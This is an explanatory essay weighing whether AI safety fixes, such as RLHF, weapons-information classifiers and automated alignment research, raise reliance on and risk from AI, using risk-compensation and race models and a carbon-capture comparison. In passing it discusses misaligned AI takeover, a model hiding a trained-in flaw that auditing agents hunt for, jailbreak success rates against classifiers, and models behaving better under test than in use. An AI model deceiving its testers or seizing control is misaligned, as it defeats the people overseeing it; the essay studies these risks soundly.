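Cappelen and colleagues, who are philosophers, go further and argue that, under certain assumptions, AI safety measures are actively dangerous. In their example, a climber who is certain to fall is four feet up and asks you for chalk. The chalk would improve her grip and let her climb higher, but it would not prevent the fall. They say you should refuse, because a fall from four feet might break a few bones, while a fall from much higher could kill her.

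Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. An AI safety failure is certain to happen eventually. A failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have at its first failure, since they delay the failure while AI keeps improving.
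4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that nobody should provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion looks wrong. They don't apply the argument to every kind of safety. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, does not lead surgeons to build ever more dangerous scalpels. They consider three replies, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism.

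Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. If the chance of failure stayed at 1% a year, the chance of at least one failure within a century would be 63%, and it would keep rising towards certainty. But if researchers halved the annual chance every decade, the chance of ever having a failure would be only about 18%.

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety can keep improving like this. Safety depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can become. Each further step towards perfection is harder than the last, like hitting an ever smaller bullseye, whereas causing harm requires no precision. And if people use AI to improve safety, its powers to protect and to harm will fluctuate, so its power to harm will sometimes be greater.

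These are good reasons for caution, but they do not make failure certain. Engineers can combine unreliable safeguards. Two safeguards that each miss one failure in 100 will together miss one in 10,000 if they fail independently. But a capable AI system might defeat both in the same way, so engineers cannot assume independence.

Delaying a failure can be worthwhile even if the later failure would be worse, as long as it is not certain to happen. A one-in-three chance of a disaster that kills 20,000 people means fewer expected deaths than a disaster that is certain to kill 10,000. The comparison reverses if the later disaster could kill everyone. The argument therefore depends heavily on how steeply the damage grows, and Cappelen and colleagues assume that the damage may have no upper limit.

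**Mitigators** accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage, as a net does for a falling climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that harm is harder to undo than to cause, and that death is irreversible. They add that mitigation might change when failures happen. If some failures came earlier and others later, the extra damage from the later ones could outweigh the benefit of having the others sooner.

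Their own example of handles on the rock face weakens this answer. Handles make the climb easier but also give a falling climber something to grab, and Cappelen and colleagues concede that climbing with them "could be a great idea". A reliable off switch for an AI system, or a limit on what it can reach, might work the same way. Their argument is strongest against fixes that postpone a failure without making it less severe.

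Holists object to judging a safety measure by the first failure alone. In one example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but 2,000 fewer people die in total.

Cappelen and colleagues accept this example but reply that AI may be different. An early disaster might prompt people to prevent later ones, and AI that seems safe might attract more money, which would bring the final disaster sooner. They admit that this makes the overall effect complicated. Other holists think that the benefits of AI outweigh even a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues consider that claim too speculative to rely on.

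Their answer has a problem if failures repeat. Suppose AI disasters would happen in years 5, 10, 15 and 20, each worse than the last, and a safety measure prevents the ones in years 5 and 15. The first disaster now comes in year 10 and is worse than the one in year 5 would have been. But the world suffers two disasters instead of four, and both would have happened without the measure too.

The early disaster avoids this result only if it changes what people do next, perhaps by frightening governments into stopping the development of more powerful AI. Cappelen and colleagues argue, against holists who expect people to learn from failures, that organisations may apply the lessons too slowly. If so, an early disaster is less useful as a warning and there is less reason to allow it.

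The argument also leaves out the climber's option to come down. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and limits on hardware as possible responses. A government that adopted such limits could still support safety work, since the limits would stop AI from becoming more powerful while that work continued.

### When better safety leads a developer to take more risk

In the climber argument, AI grows more powerful regardless of what its developer wants. Trammell instead lets the developer choose how much capability to deploy, and examines how other people's safety work affects that choice. Deploying more capability in response to safety work is risk compensation, as with Peltzman's drivers. Trammell suggests that RLHF may already have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models.

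In the basic model, *S* is the amount of safety work and *C* the level of capabilities that the developer deploys, measured by how much the developer values them. The system either causes a catastrophe, which counts as zero, or works safely. The developer values the safe outcome at *C + k*, where *k* is how much better it considers life without AI than the catastrophe. The chance of survival is *e^(−C/S)*, which falls with more capability and rises with more safety work. The developer therefore maximises

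*e^(−C/S) × (C + k)*

Differentiating with respect to *C* and setting the result to zero gives

*e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S] = 0*

so the best choice is *C = S − k*, or zero if *S* is smaller than *k*. Putting this back into the chance of survival gives *e^(−(1 − k/S))* whenever the developer deploys anything. The effect of safety work then depends on *k*:

- If *k* is zero, the chance of survival is always about 37%. The developer uses every improvement in safety to deploy more capability, which fully offsets the benefit.
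- If *k* is positive, safety work backfires. Below *S = k* the developer deploys nothing and everyone survives. Above it, the chance of survival falls towards 37% as safety work increases.
- If *k* is negative, meaning that the developer considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe, safety work raises the chance of survival towards 37%.

Trammell considers a positive *k* the most plausible case. In this model, safety work reduces the risk added by each unit of capability. A developer that already values life without AI has been holding back on capabilities, and this reduction leads it to give up some safety in exchange for more capability.

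The result changes when Trammell caps *C* to represent a limit on how much capability the developer could use or build. The table shows the outcomes with a cap of 4 and *k* = 1.

| Safety work (*S*) | Capabilities deployed (*C*) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 5 | 4 (the cap) | 45% |
| 10 | 4 | 67% |
| 40 | 4 | 90% |

More safety work lowers the chance of survival until the developer reaches the cap, and raises it after that. In this example, safety work has to rise from 2 to 8 before the chance of survival is back at 61%. Trammell compares this to flying. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer people would die in crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers would have gained very little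 from more reckless flying.

Overestimating safety can make matters worse. If the developer thinks people have done twice as much safety work as they have, it chooses *C = 2S − k*. With *S* = 2 and *k* = 1, it deploys 3 units of capability instead of 1, and the chance of survival drops from 61% to 22%. The false sense of security that Guest and colleagues describe would have this effect.

These percentages describe the formula, not actual AI systems. Trammell shows that some other formulas give the same pattern, but doesn't say whether risk compensation is large or small for AI. In other fields, the safety improvements that researchers have measured have usually done some good, partly because people take time to adjust their behaviour. That delay can also mislead researchers, who may see the benefit of their work long before people offset it by taking more risks.

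One commenter on the post objected that AI companies were not holding back much for safety, so safety work could do little to loosen their restraint. Trammell largely agreed that this was true in 2024, but expected it to change as systems brought larger benefits and larger risks. The argument therefore fits AI better as companies become more cautious.

Another commenter doubted that company staff and outside safety researchers want different things, and thought they mainly disagree about how large the risk is. If so, a backfire in the basic model is less of a problem, because the developer accepts a lower chance of survival in return for benefits that the researchers value equally. The backfire is still a serious problem if the developer underestimates the risk, or if the public, which bears most of the risk, values survival more than the developer does.

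Trammell advises looking for safety work that is hard to offset. Researchers could work on the safety of medium-capability systems that companies would deploy anyway, without making the most powerful systems safer to deploy by the same amount. Governments could cap capabilities as well as require more safety. They could also require tests that show developers how dangerous a system is, since a developer who learns that a system is dangerous has a reason to hold back.

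### Safety improvements in a race

Competition gives developers another reason to turn a safety improvement into more capability. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore a model of companies racing to build a risky technology. According to Modeling Cooperation, which built the app, each company chooses between a safer system and one that performs better and is more likely to win the race.

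A safety breakthrough lets every company build the same system with less risk. A company can take that benefit as safety, or it can build a riskier, higher-performing system to beat its rivals. The outcome depends on how close the companies are to the "performance boundary", where further performance becomes too expensive:

- Companies that are well below the boundary can raise performance until they have used up the whole safety gain. Small improvements may then have no effect on total risk.
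- Companies at the boundary cannot usefully raise performance, so any safety improvement reduces risk.
- A breakthrough can increase total risk only if it works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

The boundary has the same effect as Trammell's cap. It also means that safety research may do the most good when companies are reckless, because they already build the most powerful systems they can. More careful companies can become less careful as safety improves, but a large enough improvement takes them to the boundary, after which further safety work helps. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research also moves the boundary by helping companies invent more powerful technology, which is Guest and colleagues' relative progress problem.

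Backfiring is easier to produce in a related model of two rival states, from a preliminary paper by Stafford and colleagues. Each state gradually learns more about a technology and decides in each round whether to deploy its most powerful version, deploy a weaker and safer one, or wait. The first to deploy successfully wins. A disaster is worse for both states than losing the race.

In one of their examples, hostility between the states is fairly low, and the most powerful version risks causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. If that risk is above about 20%, both states wait, and they use the safer version if the state that is behind catches up. If it is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Lowering the risk from just above 20% to just below 17% therefore makes a disaster more likely overall. Lowering it much further makes the race safer again,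 since the states are already taking the largest risks they can.

Hostility between states never makes a disaster less likely, but it does make safety research more likely to help. Bitter enemies will deploy dangerous technology anyway, so making it safer saves lives. States on better terms are more cautious to begin with, and safer technology can make them less so. Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes delay sharing a small safety advance until they can offer a larger one, but they do not conclude that safety research is harmful in general.

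In the same model, a state that is behind but can still win may take more risks than one that has caught up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (*Falling Behind*, 2026) found similar behaviour in people who played a simple race game in pairs. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. This is evidence that competition encourages risk-taking, but it doesn't show that a safety improvement would have made the players more reckless.

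*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and specialists that adapt it for particular uses. In the model, a weak safety standard that covers only the specialists can backfire, while a suitable standard for both improves safety and performance. The model covers regulation, not technical fixes, but it likewise suggests that small, partial measures are the most likely to fall short.

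### Dependence on AI that behaves as intended

An AI safety fix could work perfectly and still leave people worse off if they lose influence over their own society. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of influence "gradual disempowerment" and argue that it can happen without a sudden takeover or power-seeking AI. They also argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent it.

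They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy. Less visibly, companies also need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who obey the law, so a government that neglects all of these people eventually weakens itself. If AI does most of the work, companies and governments can manage without these people, and people's votes and purchases also carry less weight.

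Suppose two companies use AI systems that never malfunction and do exactly what their owners ask. One has managers check every important decision, while the other lets its system decide. If the second company is faster and cheaper, the first has to copy it or lose its customers. As other companies do the same, wages fall and households have less to spend, so companies make fewer things for them. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies, which can use their wealth to influence policy.

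Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people stay rich in absolute terms through investments or government payments, but control a shrinking share of the economy. Growth would be high, which could hide the change. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

They blame this process mainly on competition and not on safety fixes, though the fixes could still contribute. A hospital won't let an unreliable system decide on treatment, but it has less reason to keep a doctor in charge if the system becomes more reliable. Guest and colleagues likewise expect developers to use a system in more situations once its risks are lower. However, a system that is cheap and useful enough may spread without a safety fix, so it's unclear how much of the dependence would come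 from better safety.

One objection is that people could use well-behaved AI systems to defend their interests, for example by asking for advice on how to vote or by exposing a company's lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that those who keep humans in charge lose out to competitors, and that companies which profit from replacing people would also have capable AI. Competitive pressure is a serious problem for a single company, but less so for a government that can set the same rules for all companies. International competition would still limit how far one country could go.

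*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. People keep their bargaining power as long as companies and governments need them for important work, so if progress stalled before AI could do most jobs, the argument would apply only to the parts of the economy that AI had taken over.

The claim about governments is also hard to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues note, nobody has seen a society that did not need its people. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison, since their governments depend less on taxing workers. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Norwegians still work and pay taxes, though, so Norway is weak evidence about a country where AI does the work and generates the income.

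Tests on individual AI models would not detect this kind of harm, because each model could pass while people's influence declined. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for research to estimate how much influence people have lost, and for policies to protect human influence. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

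## How far the comparison between carbon capture and AI safety holds

Most arguments that safety fixes increase reliance on AI rest on theoretical models and thought experiments. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a real example. It began as alignment research and then helped turn language models into a mass-market product.

### From alignment research to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, first wrote about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2015 and joined OpenAI in 2017. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he describes RLHF as a first step towards methods in which AI systems would help people judge work they could not judge alone. The first experiments used simulated robots and Atari games. A team led by Geoffrey Irving applied RLHF to language models in 2019, and Ryan Lowe later led the effort to turn it into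 a product.

That product was InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built from OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to some of roughly 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to other prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings.
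3. The first model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training pushed the first model towards higher scores. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the version that had learned by imitation.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. In tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT's final training run took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that aligning existing models was, for the time being, a better investment than training larger ones.

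RLHF did less well at preventing harm. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful ones, about as many when the prompt made no such request, and far more when the prompt asked for toxic ones. It was no less biased than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation was perhaps that it usually followed instructions even if the result could do harm.

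OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used the same kind of training, in November 2022. By January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to a UBS study that a commenter on Christiano's post cites. UBS called it the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

### How much RLHF accelerated AI

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, criticised this history at length in *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), published on 23 August 2026. He argues that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did much to advance AI capabilities in the name of safety. At all three companies, they first helped build larger language models and then added RLHF. Ngo quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, on an early chatbot: "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

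Ngo argues that people who tend to bring about the opposite of what they intend should not hold great power, and that the field failed to hold such people to account. He includes himself in this criticism, and admits that prestige and money were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world.

Christiano had defended the work three years earlier. He argued that researchers could not study the harder problems of alignment without first building the simple solution and seeing where it failed. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and that holding it back would have hidden how capable the models already were and made later progress more abrupt.

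Ngo answers that researchers used this last argument to defend speeding up whatever they were working on. Each assumed that something else, such as the supply of chips, would limit progress later. But if safety researchers find reasons to accelerate algorithms, investment and chips, nothing would be left to limit progress.

Christiano also rejected the idea that RLHF hides problems that would otherwise force developers to find deeper solutions. In his view, a company that runs into such a problem simply applies RLHF later or uses a cruder trick. This is a good reply to the suggestion that Bing's erratic chatbot did the world a service.

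In the comments on Christiano's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of additional investment in AI and credited RLHF with most of that effect. Christiano at first found this unreasonable, but agreed it was plausible once he learned that Habryka was counting total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year, which made the increase 2–5%. However, Christiano estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

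Part of the remaining disagreement is about what would have replaced RLHF. Christiano thinks that a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have done almost as well. Ngo disagrees, citing a small InstructGPT model that beat a model more than 100 times its size. Ngo describes the larger model as trained by imitation, but it was the original GPT-3, which had no such training, so the result does not separate the effect of RLHF from the effect of imitation. Another comparison in the same paper does separate them: raters preferred InstructGPT to a 175-billion-parameter model trained only by imitation about 73% of the time. RLHF therefore made a real difference to quality, although raters' preferences do not show how well a product would sell, and ChatGPT was also free and easy to use.

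RLHF probably brought mass use of chatbots forward by weeks or months. There is much weaker evidence that it held back a larger change. In 2022 hardly any government or company planned to restrict language models or do without them, so there was little for RLHF to deter. Unlike carbon capture, which can keep existing plants open, RLHF helped bring a new technology into use.

### Releases that depend on safeguards

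Filters on AI systems resemble carbon capture more closely than RLHF does, because they catch harmful output and leave the model unchanged. At least one company's own rules made them a condition of release. Under its policy in 2025, Anthropic would not release a model that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, unless it first added a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3.

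In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached this level, and it released the model with the protections switched on. These include classifiers, separate models that check questions and answers for dangerous weapons information in real time. Anthropic also limited how fast data can leave its servers, to make the model harder to steal. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definite proof that the agent could help a novice do severe biological harm, but it released the system with the safeguards that its policy requires for systems with that ability.

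Anthropic had published a test of its classifiers earlier that year. Of 10,000 artificially generated attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous answers, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by about 24%.

Whether such a filter reduces harm depends on what would have happened without it, as with capture at a coal plant. If Anthropic would have released the model anyway, the filter blocks about 95% of the attempts that would have succeeded. If Anthropic would have withheld the model, releasing it with the filter adds some risk, because a few attempts still get through. In that case, the filter could lead into the "dangerous valley" that Guest and colleagues describe.

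Holding the model back would also have achieved less if a competitor had released a similar one a few months later with weaker filters. But a company can rewrite its own rules, and competition gives it a reason to. The policy was a little like the British requirement that new coal stations capture part of their CO2 from the start, except that the British rule was imposed by a government.

### Promised AI researchers and promised carbon removal

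Some AI companies hope that future AI systems will do much of the work of making later systems safe. In July 2023 OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. It planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and promised the project 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite a report that the team never received the promised computing power, and suggest that the plan may be obsolete. They add that Google DeepMind's safety plan also relies on future AI to improve human oversight, or even make it unnecessary. According to Ngo, Anthropic pushed hard towards automating alignment research in the year before his post.

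The promise of a future AI safety fix has the same form as the promise of future carbon removal. A company builds more powerful models now, and safety methods that do not yet exist in the required form are supposed to deal with the danger later. If those methods fail, the models will already exist, just as the CO2 is already in the air when a removal plant fails.

AI systems have delivered more of what their developers promised than carbon removal has. In July 2025 Anthropic reported on AI agents that investigate other models for hidden flaws. The researchers had trained a flaw into a model, and a single agent found the cause in just over 10% of its attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI in tasks that people find hard to judge, commented on Ngo's post that AI systems now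 help investigate models' behaviour and help with alignment training. They speed up this work much less than they speed up tasks whose results a computer can check.

Much of alignment research consists of judgements that are hard to check. An AI system's report that a model has no dangerous aims can be wrong without anybody noticing, whereas a program either passes its tests or fails them. The system that wrote the report might also share the fault it was looking for.

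The same commenter describes the plan as a chain in which each generation of AI must not seize control and must be able and willing to help make the next one safe. The longer the chain, the more reliable each step has to be. If each step independently has a 95% chance of success, a chain of ten steps succeeds only about 60% of the time. Ngo objects that nobody has a good measure of how close a system is to taking over, so the plan can appear to work until the moment it fails.

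Carbon removal and automated alignment also differ in whether developing them could worsen the problem they are meant to solve. Nobody has to burn more coal to develop an air capture machine, but an AI system good enough to do alignment research will probably also be good at making AI more powerful. Ngo expects automating alignment research to speed up AI's self-improvement more than its supporters think. He suggests that if companies had tried it a few years earlier, they might have invented reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) in the process.

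Anderson and Peters wanted governments to fund carbon removal but plan their emission cuts as if it would fail. An AI company could likewise pay for automated alignment research while developing new models only as fast as its present safety methods allow. Neither OpenAI's 2023 promise nor the chain of improving systems includes such a limit.

### The system safety critique

Engineers who study accidents in aircraft, power stations and hospitals have a different objection to AI safety fixes. They argue that even a fix that works changes one component and leaves the dangerous system around it in place. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this tradition, called system safety, to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (The AUC is a measure of how well a model sorts cases.) They write that good results are necessary but do not establish that the whole system is safe, whether they come from alignment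 training, filters, benchmarks or "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

Accidents can happen even when every component does what its designers specified. Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX and pointed out to regulators that the subsystem had worked well in a military tanker. The version in the 737 MAX differed in important ways, and Boeing did not tell the pilots. A series of fatal accidents followed. The subsystem's good record in one aircraft was poor evidence that it would be safe in another with different crews.

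Kroll and colleagues also describe an American system that selected patients for additional care, using their past medical costs to measure how ill they were. Because less money is spent on Black patients with the same conditions, the system underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias. Better predictions of cost would not have helped, so somebody had to notice that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

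Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology had made a similar case against the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts, a week after it came out. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) objects that the report focuses on technical measures, although the report acknowledges that these come with no guarantees and that tests often miss hazards. In his view, developers can design safety only into a whole system, never into a model alone, and "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. A hospital can work out how a system that calculates drug doses might fail on its wards, but nobody can do this for every possible use of a chatbot.

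A related criticism is that the word "safe" can make harmful uses look respectable. The computer scientist Deepak P, in *AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic* (2024), gives the examples of racist predictive policing and of software that sets low pay for gig workers. Such a system could pass its safety tests and resist hackers, yet still cause harm by doing what its owner wants. The scrubber had the same limitation, since it removed sulphur but left the CO2.

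Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks from AI: a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of aligned AI, a war to stop a rival from building powerful AI, a build-up of smaller disruptions, and gradual disempowerment. Perfect alignment would directly address the risk of takeover, but it would do little about the risk of war and could make misuse easier.

The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team replies that current models could do a great deal of damage and mostly don't because they refuse to, though safeguards help somewhat. This exchange was under Ngo's post and didn't involve the system safety researchers, but the reply also applies to their argument, because an AI system that refuses to help make a weapon prevents harm even if the company that built it has a bad safety culture.

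Both positions can be right. Kroll and colleagues take their title from Ralph Nader's book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*. Seat belts saved lives without changing how much people drove, safer roads and stricter rules on manufacturers saved more, and nobody had to choose between these measures. The critique applies more strongly to companies and governments that treat a good test result as a reason to stop looking for hazards elsewhere.

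In their work on system safety, Kroll and colleagues want senior staff responsible for safety, rewards for employees who raise doubts, and designs that remove a hazard instead of guarding against it. These changes also don't require replacement, and an AI company could make all of them and keep growing. Dobbe's position is closer to structural change, because following it would mean building more systems for particular purposes and fewer meant to do everything.

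### The four questions applied to both

The questions drawn earlier from scrubbers, catalytic converters and cigarette filters give different answers for different AI safety measures.

| Question | Carbon capture at power stations | RLHF | Filters against weapons information | AI systems doing alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it work at scale? | No station has sustained a high rate on its entire exhaust | Yes for following instructions, only partly for preventing harm | Yes in tests; success against determined attackers is less certain | Unproven |
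| Is it deployed? | On seven coal plants, otherwise mostly promised | Yes, throughout the chatbot industry | Yes, on some leading models | In part, but the main benefit is still a promise |
| Is a substitute available? | Usually, in wind, solar and storage | Disputed | Disputed | Slower development, with people doing more of the research |
| Does it raise total use? | It can keep a plant open for longer; the overall effect is unknown | Yes | Yes, where a release depends on them | Probably, since it needs more powerful models |

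RLHF is most like the catalytic converter. Both work, companies adopted both quickly, and both made a product acceptable to far more people. Automated alignment research is more like carbon removal, and the critics' strongest argument, about promised fixes, applies to it.

Cigarette filters worked on smoking machines but not for smokers, and all the AI safety measures could fail in a similar way. A model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use, and attackers adapt to a model's safety filters once they are in place.

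### Cost, measurement, substitutes and growth

Carbon capture mostly adds to a power company's costs, whereas RLHF made a model more valuable at little expense. Ouyang and colleagues call the performance a model loses through alignment an "alignment tax", and warn that companies may not adopt techniques that reduce performance too much. They saw lower scores on some standard tests, and reversed most of the decline by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training.

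This difference weakens the comparison on undelivered promises but strengthens it on increased use. An AI company has little reason to promise RLHF and never deliver it, as power companies did with capture, because it earns more by delivering. For the same reason, RLHF increases use more than capture does. Filters are more like capture because they need extra computation, as capture needs extra fuel, and they turn some customers away. Companies therefore have more reason to postpone or weaken filters, so outside rules matter more for filters than for RLHF.

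An operator can meter the CO2 that goes into a well. People still argued about capture rates at Petra Nova and Gorgon, but they could settle the argument by agreeing on which emissions to count. AI safety has no comparable unit of measurement. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to mark a language model's answers as potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it required too much guesswork about how the answers would be used. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time even on which answer was better.

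AI safety has no unit comparable to a tonne of CO2, so several of the rules for carbon are hard to copy. A regulator can require a coal plant to capture 90% of its CO2, but "90% safe" has no clear meaning for a chatbot. A government also cannot set separate targets for safety and capability and add up the results, as it can with carbon removal and emission cuts. It can set narrower requirements, for example that a filter must stop a certain share of known attacks, but a company may then do well on those attacks and badly on new ones.

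Wind turbines and coal plants both make electricity, so a buyer hardly notices when one replaces the other. The substitute for a general-purpose AI system depends on the task. A translator could handle a contract, a search engine could answer a simple question, and a specialised program could read X-rays. For some tasks, nothing else may do as well at the price. People who think AI will cure diseases believe that doing without it would be a large loss, while others consider most of its uses dispensable. The dispute is therefore partly about how much AI is worth, whereas supporters and critics of carbon capture rarely disagree about the value of electricity.

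AI is also still expanding, whereas the argument about capture often concerns plants near the end of their lives. When use grows, the total harm depends on

*number of uses × harm per use*

A fix that removes a share *s* of the harm per use lowers total harm only if use grows by a factor of less than *1 ÷ (1 − s)*. Total harm returns to its original level if use grows tenfold after a 90% reduction, or doubles after a 50% reduction. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 in some tasks, so twice as many such tasks would produce as many false statements as before. ChatGPT's audience far more than doubled within weeks.

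More use of AI also brings more benefits, and some of the growth would have happened without the safety fix. But growth also makes the timing of structural change important, because offices, schools and hospitals are now reorganising their work around AI, which could create a lock-in like that of fossil fuels. Changing course is easier before they have dismissed the staff who could do the work without AI.

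### Proposals to pace AI development

Structural change in AI could mean stopping the development of more powerful systems, slowing it, or keeping AI out of certain decisions. In September 2026, the idea of slowing down gained support from AI companies. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or developing capabilities more slowly so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for this pacing.

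This was a considerable change for Amodei, who had earlier called it untenable to stop the technology or even slow it substantially, because authoritarian countries would carry on. In another essay, he worried that governments' first steps were at least a year behind AI's progress, and announced a legislative proposal on testing the most advanced models.

If safety fixes always weakened the demand for larger change, the heads of companies that invest in them would be unlikely to ask for a slowdown. The episode is therefore weak evidence against the strongest version of the critics' argument. Companies lose nothing by calling for a slowdown until somebody acts on it, and oil companies have also supported climate policies in public. Critics of the September proposals warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. Pacing would also leave today's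 systems in use, so it does less than a coal phase-out and is more like a limit on building new plants.

Weinberg thought technological fixes would buy time for social reform. Pacing reverses this, because a change in how companies and governments behave would buy time for technical work. Pacing and technical work could then support each other, and Fudenberg and Koh use a model of two competing firms to examine when they would.

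Each firm chooses how fast to develop its capabilities, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed share *g* of full speed. As long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle, nothing goes wrong. Once it moves ahead, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits. In the simplest version, where the risk is the same however far ahead the firm is, two equally advanced firms both do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing if

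*yearly risk of disaster > (1 − g) × yearly profit growth from racing*

Suppose racing increases both firms' profits by 10% a year. If safety research moves at half of full speed, the firms gain from pacing once the risk is above 5% a year. At 80% of full speed, that threshold falls to 2%. Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive because the firms give up less growth by waiting for it.

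In models where a safety improvement makes developers more reckless, the improvement lowers the danger of each additional step. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can instead avoid the danger completely by staying behind a safety line, so they can gain when the line moves forward. Which kind of model fits AI better depends on whether anyone can tell where the line is. Fudenberg and Koh's model also treats safety research as separate from capabilities research, and the history of RLHF gives reason to doubt that.

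Even when both firms would gain from pacing, each may race because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of risk either racing or pacing can persist, and that very fast safety research does not rule out a race. Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest systems, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Inspecting unreleased models is therefore as important to a slowdown as metering is to carbon storage.

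One objection is that slower development would also slow safety research, since researchers learn most from the most advanced systems. Christiano expected the great majority of useful safety work to happen once systems were close to being dangerous. That is a reason to time a slowdown carefully. Carl Shulman, whom Ngo quotes, thinks that a pause would do much more good later and that an early, voluntary one could use up the opportunity. Ngo is sceptical of such calculations, which resemble an investor's plan to stay in a bubble and sell just before it bursts.

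Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would make safety research less effective, and that countries should try to cooperate before assuming their rivals will race. Researchers would still have plenty to study during a slowdown, because existing models would remain available and nobody fully understands them yet.
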